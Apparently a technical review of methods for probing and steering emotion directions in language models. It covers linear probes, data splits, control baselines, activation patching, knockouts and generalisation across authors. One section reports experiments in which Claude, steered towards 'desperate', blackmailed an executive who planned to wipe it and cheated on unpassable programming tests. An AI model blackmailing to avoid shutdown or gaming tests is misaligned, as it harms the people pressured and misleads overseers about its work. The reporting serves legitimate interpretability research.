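The 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts give 192 such equations with 2,048 unknown weights. The equations have a solution unless some text's vector is a weighted sum of the others, which almost never happens with so few texts. The probe can therefore fit any labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin flip.

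On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points however we label them, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. If four points form the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. With more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate more points however we label them. In 1965, the engineer Thomas Cover showed that a linear classifier can fit half of all possible labellings when there are twice as many points as adjustable numbers. For a probe on Llama-1B, that is about 4,100 texts. The larger models have longer vectors, so probes on them can fit even more texts.

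A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the labels follow a regular difference between the texts. A probe trained on labels set by coin flips will average an AUROC of 0.5 on new texts, because nothing about a new text predicts its label. Keeman's AUROCs come from texts outside the training groups, so they show that his labels do follow some such difference. The probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 in his vividness test are for training texts, and a probe trained on coin-flip labels could have given those texts nearly the same probabilities.

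Keeman computed a held-out score for every layer and reported the highest, which is likely to be slightly inflated by chance. The interval for Llama-8B instruct implies a standard error of about 0.004. If the scores of its 32 layers varied independently around the same true value, the highest would be about 0.008 too high on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the difference between 0.981 and 0.989. Researchers can avoid this bias by using only the training groups to choose the layer.

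### Keeping pairs and domains together

Keeman does not mention keeping matched pairs together when dividing the texts for training and testing. If he assigned texts at random, about four in five test texts had their neutral or emotional partner in the training set. This overlap probably made the probes' task harder. For example, if the neutral text about the college fund is in the training set and the rage text is in the test set, the probe has learned to associate the brother, the statement and the phone with a neutral label, so these shared details push it towards the wrong answer. The perfect detection scores are more impressive if the probes had to overcome this.

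Researchers should still keep the two texts in each pair together. They describe the same scene, so they are not independent tests, and Keeman's 192 texts are closer to 96 cases. Researchers can then also report the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the emotional text above its partner, which is a stricter score than AUROC. Even if a probe got all 96 pairs right, its failure rate on new pairs could be as high as 3 per cent.

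Splitting a domain's texts between the training and test sets is the more serious problem, especially for categorisation. The older set has four texts for each combination of emotion and domain, so when one is in the test set, on average two or three of the others are in the training set. A probe trained on grief texts about a bereavement can recognise another because it mentions a funeral or an urn, without representing anything that bereavement has in common with other causes of grief. To test for grief, the researcher has to train the probe on some domains and test it on another.

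What such a test shows depends on whether every emotion uses the same domains. Keeman lists the same six domains for all eight emotions in AIPsy-Affect, starting with financial betrayal and professional violation. But his earlier study lists the domains of grief as bereavement, the destruction of a career and the end of a relationship, and compares them with "related", not identical, domains of rage. AIPsy-Affect includes all the older texts, so either the grief texts now have domain labels that fit them loosely, or the same domain number refers to different situations for different emotions.

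The released data can show whether the emotions share the same domains, because every text has a domain number and a written domain label. Anyone can list the labels for each emotion and read the texts under them. If the domains are the same, a probe cannot identify the emotion from the topic alone. But if bereavement, for example, occurs only under grief, a probe can get a high categorisation score by recognising topics. Holding out a whole domain would still be worthwhile, since the probe would have to recognise grief in a situation it had not seen. With different domains, however, researchers could not compare different emotions in the same situation, which was Keeman's reason for using six domains.

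The researcher would train on five of the six shared domains and test on the sixth, repeating this until each domain had been tested once. The categorisation probe would have 20 texts per emotion for training and four for testing. Any drop from the score with random groups would show how much of that score came from familiar situations.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even a sound split doesn't show how much of a score comes from the probe's ability to learn arbitrary patterns. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with a control task for probes that identify a word's part of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 3. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined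 selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have relied on memorisation in the real task as well.

The control needs to assign random labels to something that recurs in both training and test texts. Whole texts would not work because none occurs twice, so memorising one text's label would not help with any other, and every probe would score about 0.5. In Keeman's sets, the labels could be assigned to combinations of emotion and domain. The researcher would create eight artificial classes by shuffling the emotions within each domain. Class A might contain the rage texts from the first domain, the ecstasy texts from the second and the grief texts from the third. A probe could learn class A only by memorising its separate groups of four texts.

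If a probe tested on randomly chosen groups scored 0.95 on the real emotions and 0.90 on the artificial classes, most of its success could come from memorising situations. If the score on the artificial classes were only 0.60, that explanation would be much weaker. With whole domains held out, the score on the artificial classes should fall to about 0.5, because the probe could not have learned the new domain's labels. The score on the real emotions should stay well above 0.5 if the model represents them across situations.

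A second baseline keeps the probe and the real labels but replaces the model with an untrained copy that has the same architecture but random weights. It has learned nothing about language or emotion, but its activations still depend on the text. A newly initialised transformer spreads attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token contains something like a randomly transformed average of the text's words. A probe on these activations therefore works much like a bag-of-words classifier, though it can also use punctuation, such as a large number of full stops.

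Keeman reports neither baseline. If a probe on an untrained Llama-1B detected affect with an AUROC of 0.98, the words and punctuation of his texts would be almost enough to separate them, and the trained model's score of 1.000 would be little evidence of what the model has learned. An AUROC of 0.7 would show that training matters, but not that it produces a representation of emotion. Training might only teach the model that "funeral" and "died" are similar. Shuffling the words of each text before giving it to the trained model would help test this, because the model would still know the words but would no longer see them in sentences. All these tests use the existing texts and need little computing power, since Keeman ran his experiments on a laptop.

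### Too few texts for some questions

Keeman also used the older set to test whether texts about the same emotion in different domains are more similar than texts about different emotions. This comes closer to testing for a general representation of grief than a probe score with random groups does. He measured the gap between the two average cosine similarities for eight emotions in six models, then used a permutation test to compare it with the gaps that arise when the labels are shuffled.

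Most gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005. In Keeman's simulations, the test had 80 per cent power only for gaps of at least 0.009, meaning it would detect a true gap of that size four times out of five. He estimates its power for the observed gaps at 20 to 40 per cent. That estimate fits gaps of 0.004 or 0.005, but under a normal approximation the power for a gap of 0.001 is below 10 per cent. Estimating power from the observed gaps is also risky because those gaps are noisy. It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter.

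None of the 48 tests was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the significant results. The correction compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/48, or about 0.001, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. The two smallest, 0.004 in Gemma-9B base and 0.006 in Llama-8B instruct, were both for grief and were above their limits. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, two or more of the 48 would have *p*-values below 0.01 about 8 per cent of the time.

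Keeman finds it notable that grief stood out in two independent models. But both models processed the same texts, so their agreement does not replace a test on new texts. Jeong's comparison of models has the same limitation.

The two grief results also show that the threshold of 0.009 does not apply to every model. The gaps were 0.030 in Gemma-9B base and 0.154 in Llama-8B instruct, or 3 and 17 times the threshold. If gaps of 0.009 were usually detectable in these models, gaps this large would have had far smaller *p*-values. Calculating back from the *p*-values, we estimate that 80 per cent power would require a gap of about 0.03 in Gemma and 0.15 in Llama. Power has to be calculated separately for each model, because similarities vary much more in some than in others.

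Keeman called for roughly tripling the number of texts for each combination of emotion and domain, from four to 12. AIPsy-Affect still has four per combination but twice as many domains, although Keeman says it supports comparisons that four texts per combination could not resolve. The next table shows how the threshold of 0.009 would change. The third column assumes that only the texts vary and that the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. The last column assumes that domains vary as much as the texts within them.

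| Domains × texts per domain | Texts per emotion | Gap with 80% power, texts vary | Gap with 80% power, domains vary too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 (older set) | 12 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 6 × 4 (AIPsy-Affect) | 24 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 3 × 12 (Keeman's request) | 36 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| 6 × 12 | 72 | 0.0037 | 0.0059 |

If the true gap is 0.005, the new set would raise the power to about 60 per cent before any correction for multiple tests. Keeman also based the request for three times as many texts on the top of the observed range. Detecting a gap of 0.001 would take 81 times as many texts, or 972 per emotion.

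If domains differ, the six domains of AIPsy-Affect are a better choice than the 12 texts per combination that Keeman asked for. Writing more texts about bereavement gives a better estimate for bereavement, but only new situations can show whether the result holds for grief in general. A researcher with time to write another 24 texts per emotion is therefore better off adding six new domains before adding more texts to the existing ones.

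## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

More texts and more domains would make a probe's score more trustworthy, but the score would still show only that a classifier can read emotion from the activations. The fourth step in a claim about a model is that the model uses this information, for example when it predicts the next word. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

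### Why a model may ignore readable information

A probe and the model's later layers start from the same activation vector but weight its entries differently. The researcher fits the probe's weights to predict a label, while the later layers got their weights from training on text. Let *M* be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "anger" minus that of "joy". A small change *δ* in the activations changes *M* by about

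Δ*M* ≈ *g* · *δ*

where *g* is the gradient, a vector that lists how fast *M* changes with each entry of the activations. If emotional and neutral texts differ along a direction perpendicular to *g*, a probe can separate them perfectly while *M* hardly responds to the difference. The model may need that information only for some other task, or not at all.

Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that best detects it may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose one entry of the activations reflects both sentiment and text length, and another reflects only length. A good probe subtracts some of the second entry from the first to cancel out length. If both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate 0.9 within each class, and positive texts score 1 higher than negative ones on the first entry only, then the first entry alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, while the first minus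 0.9 times the second gives 0.95. But adding this probe's direction to the activations would also change their information about length.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations for the two classes, *Σ* describes how activations vary within a class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as the better probe above does. A very large *λ* gives the plain difference between the averages, which is how researchers compute emotion vectors. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction would do better only because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness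 and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions with formulas, whereas Keeman trained probes, but the result is a reason not to judge an emotion vector by a probe's AUROC.

### Four ways to change the activations

In patching, the researcher saves the activation vector at one layer and token while the model processes a source text. The researcher then runs the model on a target text, replaces the vector at the corresponding layer and token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run.

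A knockout deletes the contribution of one part of a layer. Knocking out the attention part, for example, leaves *h* + *m* instead of *h* + *a* + *m*.

Steering adds a direction *v*, usually at many tokens:

*h*′ = *h* + *sη*‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars denote a vector's length. The sign *s* is +1 or −1, and *η* sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation vector. With *η* = 0.05, the added vector is 5 per cent as long.

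Subspace removal deletes whatever part of the activations lies along a set of directions:

*h*′ = *h* − *βQQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, and *β* is the fraction to remove. If *h* is (3, 4) and *Q* contains only the direction (1, 0), full removal (*β* = 1) leaves (0, 4). The vector's squared length falls from 25 to 16, a drop of 36 per cent.

Steering tests whether a direction can influence the output, while removal tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ. In the maze study, steering along a valence direction changed some moves, but removing that direction before maze training changed almost nothing. Both methods need random directions as controls, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model.

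### What Keeman's patches transfer

Keeman patched the vector at the colon after "Answer", just before the model names an emotion. The table gives his success rates at the best layer for the three models he reports in detail.

| Model | Within keyword-rich texts | Within keyword-free texts | Rich into free, same emotion | Rich into free, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B instruct | 75.0% | 44.6% | 87.5% | 100% |
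| Llama-8B instruct | 87.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-9B base | 87.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

The last two columns matter most to Keeman's argument. Patches from a keyword-rich text into a keyword-free text about the same emotion succeeded for 6 or 7 of 8 pairs, and patches between different emotions succeeded for all 17 pairs. He infers that a patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotionally important, rather than a particular emotion, and that the model then correctly identifies the emotion of the target text.

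This inference conflicts with his definition of success, which is that the model's prediction shifts towards the source emotion. By that definition, patching rage into a grief text succeeds when the prediction moves towards rage. A success rate of 100 per cent would then mean that the patches reliably transferred the particular emotion, the opposite of his conclusion. His conclusion would make sense if success meant naming the target text's emotion, but he does not describe the score that way. His chance level of 12.5 per cent fits both definitions, since each would involve naming one emotion out of eight.

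Patching at this position can also transfer the model's entire answer. The next word depends only on the last token's vector after the final layer, so replacing that vector would reproduce the source text's answer exactly, whatever the target text said. After a patch at an earlier layer, the model can still draw on the target text through attention, but less so as fewer layers remain. The best layer for different-emotion patches was 26 of 32 in Llama-8B and 26 of 42 in Gemma.

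Keeman's confidence intervals for patches within one kind of text fit a sample of 56 pairs, the number of ways to combine eight source emotions with seven different targets. Five of the six success rates then correspond to 28, 35, 42, 49 and 49 successful pairs, all multiples of seven, and the sixth to 25. We would expect this pattern if there was one text per emotion and, in most cases, only one of the two texts decided the outcome. If it was the source text, the patch probably carried over the model's answer. If it was the target text, the patch had little effect or acted as Keeman suggests. The results for individual pairs would show which text decided the outcome.

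Seven of 8 same-emotion patches succeeded (87.5 per cent), compared with all 17 different-emotion patches (100 per cent). This difference, which Keeman calls the key to interpretation, comes from a single failure. If both kinds were equally reliable and exactly one of the 25 patches failed, it would be a same-emotion patch 32 per cent of the time. Finding the same pattern in several models adds little evidence if they all processed the same pairs.

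Keeman reports no patches from neutral texts, although these would be the most useful control. The next table shows which answer the model should give after patching under each of three explanations.

| What the patch transfers | Rage text into grief text | Neutral text into grief text | Rage text into neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general signal of emotional importance | "Grief" becomes more likely | "Grief" becomes less likely | Some emotion, not especially rage |
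| The source text's emotion | "Rage" becomes more likely | "Grief" becomes less likely | "Rage" becomes more likely |
| Only a cue that an answer is due | "Grief" becomes more likely | "Grief" becomes more likely | No particular emotion |

The matched pairs in AIPsy-Affect would suit all three tests. A researcher could patch the vector from the text about the emptied college fund into the text about the growing fund and record the probabilities of all eight emotions instead of one success score.

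### Knocking out layers

Keeman also knocked out the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, one at a time, and measured how well the models still named the emotion. In Llama-1B instruct, knocking out the attention part of layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5 per cent on keyword-rich texts and by 91.7 per cent on keyword-free ones. He calls a part critical if knocking it out reduces accuracy by more than 20 per cent. By this standard, one of the model's 16 attention parts was critical for keyword-rich texts and 12 for keyword-free ones, though the accompanying discussion also gives the second figure as 13. In Gemma-9B instruct, no part was critical for either kind of text.

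Keeman concludes that categorising emotions without keywords requires processing spread over many layers. But the reported percentages seem to be relative to the model's original accuracy, so a model that starts with fewer correct answers can pass the 20 per cent threshold by losing only a few. A layer whose loss hurts this task may also be necessary for everything else the model does. The obvious control would repeat the knockouts while the model answers an unemotional question about the same texts, such as where each scene takes place. Accuracy at naming emotions also can't test Keeman's claim about affect detection, because a model may detect that a text is emotional and still name the wrong emotion.

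### Steering Claude with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues computed their 171 emotion vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, then applied the neutral-text clean-up that Hollowell later copied. They say their main findings also hold without the clean-up, and that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, they asked Claude to choose between each pair of 64 activities, which ranged from helpful tasks to fraud. They used the choices to score the activities with Elo, the chess rating system. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (*r* = −0.74). They then steered with one vector at a time while the model processed the names of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities'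 scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over a rival half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preferences predicted the effect of steering with it well (*r* = 0.85). The steering was strong, with each vector scaled to half the length of a typical activation vector.

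Much smaller pushes changed behaviour in tests of misconduct. In one scenario, Claude reads emails which reveal that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72 per cent of runs when pushed 5 per cent towards "desperate", and in 66 per cent when pushed 5 per cent away from "calm". The opposite pushes reduced blackmail to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when pushed 10 per cent away from "desperate", and in about 70 per cent when pushed 10 per cent towards it.

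The effects differed between emotions in ways that general disruption or unpleasantness would not explain. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Weak steering towards "angry" increased it, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. These results are good evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour.

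### Steering does not settle what the vector means

A steering effect shows that a direction influences behaviour, but the direction's name still comes from the texts used to compute it. Keeman points out that the "desperate" vector may still act through the vocabulary around the word. Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that vocabulary is at least part of the effect, since the words the vector makes most likely include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

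If the vector only encouraged such words, though, we would expect the steered model to write in a desperate tone. In a programming task where steering towards "desperate" raised cheating from 30 to 100 per cent, Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear signs of desperation in the model's reasoning. The model calmly worked out a shortcut that would pass the tests. The stories' vocabulary may also be less of a problem than Keeman suggests, since none of the similar stories that Hollowell checked named its own emotion.

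The plots of the stories are a more serious concern. The team's own warning about stereotyped stories applies here, because desperate characters in fiction often lie, steal or threaten someone. The vector averages activations over nearly the whole story, so it may partly represent rule-breaking. Steering with it could then increase blackmail without involving any representation of desperation. A researcher could test this by computing a second vector from stories in which desperate people behave honestly. If this vector increased blackmail just as much, rule-breaking in the plots would be an unlikely explanation.

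Keyword-free texts can help to separate the other explanations. Suppose a researcher computes one vector from keyword-rich texts and another from matched keyword-free pairs. If *u* is the second vector scaled to length 1, the first splits into two parts:

*v*(rich) = (*v*(rich) · *u*) *u* + *r*

The first part lies along the keyword-free direction, and *r* is what remains. The researcher would scale both parts to the same length and steer with each separately. If only the first changed behaviour, the effect would not depend on emotion words. If *r* worked just as well, the original steering result could come from vocabulary or from any other difference between the two sets. AIPsy-Affect has no category for desperation, so this test would need new pairs. The dataset has 24 pairs for each emotion it covers. If those texts are as noisy as the stories in the split-half test, a vector from 24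 of them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 to the true direction (the square root of 0.69). That is close enough for steering, although a larger set would give a cleaner *r*.

Steering can also act through the model's own writing, because a steered model produces gloomier text and then reads that text when it makes a choice. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated steering's internal effect from its effect through the text. A model wrote passages, without steering, about its visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it reread the passages and steered it along a valence direction only during those about one zone. They turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible words were the same in every condition, yet the model's choices followed the direction of steering. Random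 directions of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of seven models.

Berg and Kaiser also checked whose state the push affected. The effect on choice was about the same when the passages described someone else's visit, and it extended to the model's predictions about a third person who had visited neither zone. They conclude that the model treats the valence as a property of the zone. A direction can therefore influence choices as a theory of emotion predicts without representing how any particular character feels.

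### Matching the size of the change

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests whether two small Qwen2.5 models depend on emotion directions when they classify texts as positive or negative. The researchers computed eight emotion vectors from 7,417 GoEmotions comments, many of which name their emotion. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span a subspace of at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed this subspace from one layer and compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random seven-dimensional subspaces.

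| | Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on tweets, emotion subspace | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost on tweets, random subspace | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Share of squared length removed, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share of squared length removed, random subspace | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra loss on tweets after matching | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| Extra loss on film reviews after matching | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

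In the first two rows, the emotion subspace has a far larger effect than random directions, but some of that effect may come simply from making a bigger change to the activations. A random subspace of seven dimensions out of 896 holds on average 7/896, or 0.78 per cent, of an activation vector's squared length. The emotion subspace held about six times as much in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger one.

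The researchers therefore removed only part of the emotion component, choosing *β* for each text so that the change was as large as in random removal. The extra loss on tweets fell from 8.55 to 2.39 points in the smaller model and from 9.21 to 1.10 in the larger. Both remained significant after the Holm correction for eight comparisons (*p* = 0.002 and 0.042), but a stricter interval for the larger model included zero. On film reviews, neither effect was significant after correction. With 600 texts per test, the differences amount to about 14 tweets and 4 reviews in the smaller model, and about 7 tweets and 3 reviews in the larger.

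Matching makes the comparison fairer but weakens the test. The squared length of the change grows with *β*², so typical values of *β* must have been about 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger. This left more than half of the emotion component in the smaller model and almost four-fifths in the larger. Researchers could instead remove the whole emotion component and enlarge the random subspaces to match. About 42 random dimensions in the smaller model, or 166 in the larger, would remove as much as the seven emotion dimensions did.

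Random directions are also a weak control, because the model may make little use of most of them. A stricter control would be to group the same comments by topic, compute eight topic vectors in the same way and remove those. If removing the topic vectors reduced accuracy as much as removing the emotion vectors, the drop would be little evidence that the model uses emotion in particular.

The emotion subspace also overlaps heavily with ordinary sentiment. When the researchers computed a sentiment direction from positive and negative texts, between 41 and 67 per cent of its squared length lay in the emotion subspace, compared with about 1 per cent or less for random subspaces. Removing "emotion" therefore removes much of what the models need to tell positive from negative, and the researchers say their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. To test for one, researchers could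 remove only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the sentiment direction. They would also need a different task, since a model can classify a tweet as negative without telling anger from fear.

The steering results show how much random controls can change a conclusion. The researchers combined the emotion vectors into a valence direction and steered Qwen-3B with it on tweets. A push of 5 per cent changed the log-odds of "positive" by 0.276, but the most effective of 50 random directions changed them by 0.590, so chance could explain the result. After the researchers removed components common in neutral text, the valence direction changed the log-odds by 1.214, more than any random direction. In these models, the conclusion depended on this clean-up, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that their conclusions did not.

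### A significant direction with no detectable effect

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions, objected to their correct answers, and recorded whether each model kept its answer or switched to a wrong one. They computed a direction from the questions that had produced both outcomes by subtracting the average activation before the model kept its answer from the average before it switched. They tested this direction on questions left out of the calculation and compared its AUROC with a significance threshold from shuffled labels. Then they removed the direction at every layer and counted the switches on a separate set of questions.

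| Model | AUROC | Significance threshold | Switches before removal | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The direction was significant in all three models, but removing it had a detectable effect only in Qwen-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil say that removal in Qwen-1.5B "does nothing", which is too strong because its interval includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen-7B. Llama-8B is the better example of a direction that can be read from a model but that the model doesn't depend on, since its interval excludes a reduction that large. But about 13 per cent of Llama-8B's replies degenerated into repetition, both with and without the removal, so the model was not behaving normally.

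They conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters to behaviour, while statistical significance does not. The claim about significance is sound. A significance test checks whether the direction carries any information about the outcome, and a large enough sample can make a very weak direction significant. The claim about quality depends on three models, and the effects don't follow the order of the AUROCs, because the middle model moved slightly in the wrong direction. A high AUROC can also come from an obvious difference in the prompts. Their positive control, which only had to tell conversations with an objection from those without one, scored 1.000 in all eight models they probed.

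Keeman's detection probes have the same perfect score, and he has not reported what happens when their directions are removed. A researcher could remove the detection direction while a model replied to the father in each version of the college fund story. If the model normally uses that direction, its reply to the rage text should become more like its reply to the neutral one. The model should still be able to say how many transactions the statement lists, since both versions give the number as six. Removing random subspaces and topic directions of equal size would show how much of any change in the replies was specific to the detection direction.

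## How far a result from one set of texts extends

Suppose that removing the detection direction changed a model's reply to the father in the college fund story. Researchers would then know that the model uses this direction on the texts in their experiment. But they usually want to draw a conclusion about rage in general, including in texts nobody has written yet, which requires treating their texts as a sample.

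### Texts as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as if they were the whole language. An experimenter might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people and find that they read the nouns faster. The usual statistical test allowed for differences between people, but not for differences between words of the same type. If a few of the nouns happened to be very common, the result could be significant, and testing another 500 people would make it more so. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In statistics, a factor such as "word" is fixed if the researcher cares only about the particular words tested, and random if those words stand for a larger population.

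Models in emotion probing correspond to the participants in a psychology experiment. Testing a hundred more models on the texts that Keeman or Jeong used would make the results more certain only for those texts. In 1999, the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark that the problem he raised is smaller when experimenters match the items in the two conditions, because matching removes much of the variation between items. Keeman's matched pairs have this advantage, but matching does not remove differences that run through every pair.

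Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell described two problems in 1979. Mono-operation bias arises when researchers represent a construct with a single example, which leaves out part of the construct and adds features that aren't part of it. Mono-method bias arises when they use many examples but present or record them all in the same way. AIPsy-Affect has 24 rage texts, so mono-operation bias is a minor concern. But all 24 are short third-person stories by the same writer, which is a clear case of mono-method bias.

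### Why one author is not enough

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, gives a way to calculate how far a measurement extends. It divides the variation in scores among the conditions that could have been different. Let *y* be the amount by which a probe scores an emotional text above its neutral partner. Then

*y* = *μ* + *E* + *D* + *A* + *ED* + *EA* + *DA* + *EDA* + *T*

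Here *μ* is the overall average, and *E*, *D* and *A* are the effects of the emotion, the domain and the author. The products are interactions. For example, *ED* is large if rage stands out more in stories about money than in stories about illness, and *EA* is large if some authors write better about grief and others about rage. *T* is what remains, the difference between texts by the same author with the same emotion and domain. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

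σ²(*y*) = σ²(*E*) + σ²(*D*) + σ²(*A*) + σ²(*ED*) + σ²(*EA*) + σ²(*DA*) + σ²(*EDA*) + σ²(*T*)

With one author, *A* is the same for every text, so it shifts the average but adds no variation within the set. *EA* varies only together with *E*, so an estimate of σ²(*E*) is actually an estimate of σ²(*E*) + σ²(*EA*). In the same way, *DA* merges with *D*, and *EDA* with *ED*. The usual estimate of the variance between authors divides by the number of authors minus one, which here is zero. A researcher therefore can't tell from the data whether the author's share of the variance is negligible or larger than everything else.

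Adding texts by the same authors in the same domains doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of authors and domains. The next table shows the expected squared error when a researcher uses the average score for one emotion to estimate the average over all possible authors and domains. It is based on invented variances of 1 for the author (*A* and *EA* together), 2 for the domain (*D* and *ED* together) and 6 for the text, with no interaction between author and domain.

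| Design for one emotion | Texts | Error from author | Error from domain | Error from text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 author, 6 domains, 4 texts in each | 24 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 1 author, 6 domains, 40 texts in each | 240 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.36 |
| 1 author, 24 domains, 1 text in each | 24 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 authors, 6 domains, 1 text by each author in each | 24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

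A total of 24 texts by four authors gives a better estimate than 240 texts by one author. Adding new domains does not reduce the part of the error that comes from the author.

A second author would be useful, because a probe's failure on that author's texts would refute a general claim. But two authors are too few to measure how much authors differ. If author effects are normally distributed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their variance runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it with two authors, and from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it with ten.

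### What AIPsy-Affect holds constant

The same reasoning applies to every other feature that is constant in AIPsy-Affect. For each one, a researcher could add texts with a different value of that feature and test the original probe on them without retraining.

| Feature | Level in AIPsy-Affect | Possible second level | What a failure there would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Keeman | A writer who follows his rules without seeing his texts | The probe relies on his habits of style or plot |
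| Language | English | Translations of the same texts | The probe relies on English wording |
| Person | Third | The father tells the story as "I" | The probe responds to descriptions of other people |
| Form | Short narrative | The same events in text messages or a letter to the bank | The probe relies on conventions of storytelling |
| Domain | Six, mostly about families, money, work and care | A flood, a charging dog, a cup final | The probe relies on the kinds of trouble and relief found in the six domains |

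The easiest variation to test is changing "he" to "I", and Keeman expects that first-person texts may activate different processing. Translations keep his plots, so they can't show whether the result holds for texts by another author. He plans a parallel set written by several clinicians, which would make it possible to measure how much of the result depends on the author. A set by novelists or journalists would be a harder test of whether the result extends to other writers.

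A probe could also pass all five tests separately and fail on a text that combines the tested features, such as a first-person text message in Portuguese about a flood. With two levels of each feature, there are 32 combinations to test, but eight well-chosen ones are enough to estimate each feature's separate effect if the features don't interact much.

### A character, a user and the model itself

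In AIPsy-Affect, the person with the emotion is usually a character. In a conversation, a user might describe the same events by writing, "My brother has emptied my daughter's college fund," and the angry person is then the one the model has to answer. Researchers who want to monitor users' emotions need evidence from conversations, and so far that evidence is mixed.

Hong computed emotion vectors from stories and tested them in Llama 3.1 8B on 12 short messages, such as one about a child's first steps. The vector for the intended emotion had the strongest response for 9 of the 12, compared with one expected by chance. Hollowell ran a similar test in Gemma-2-27B, and the wrong vector had the strongest response for all 12 messages. Some vectors gave high readings whatever the message. After he subtracted each vector's average, the intended emotion was among the top 15 every time. He introduced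 this correction after the first test failed, so he treats the improved result only as a clue.

Neither test separates the users' emotions from the events they describe, because the users in these messages presumably feel what most people would feel about those events. A stricter test would need messages from a user who calmly describes a furious neighbour and from one who is furious about something trivial.

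A claim about the model's own state needs still more evidence. Readers can judge whether the father is enraged, but nobody has an independent way to label a model as enraged, so researchers have no labels for training or checking the probe. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which uses the emotion categories of GoEmotions, limits its claims to emotion expressed in text and warns against treating probe results as evidence of human-like emotional understanding. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments connect vectors from stories to Claude's own behavior. But a model could write its assistant's replies much as it writes a character in a story, and the vector might then describe that character. Researchers could at least compare conversations in which only the user is under threat with others in which only the assistant is.

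### Repeating the recipe in open models

Several researchers have repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' procedure in models with public weights. They compute the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. In Claude, the first component correlated with human ratings of valence and the second with ratings of arousal. The table gives the correlations.

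| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Stories per emotion | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original study) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B (Hollowell) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*) | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
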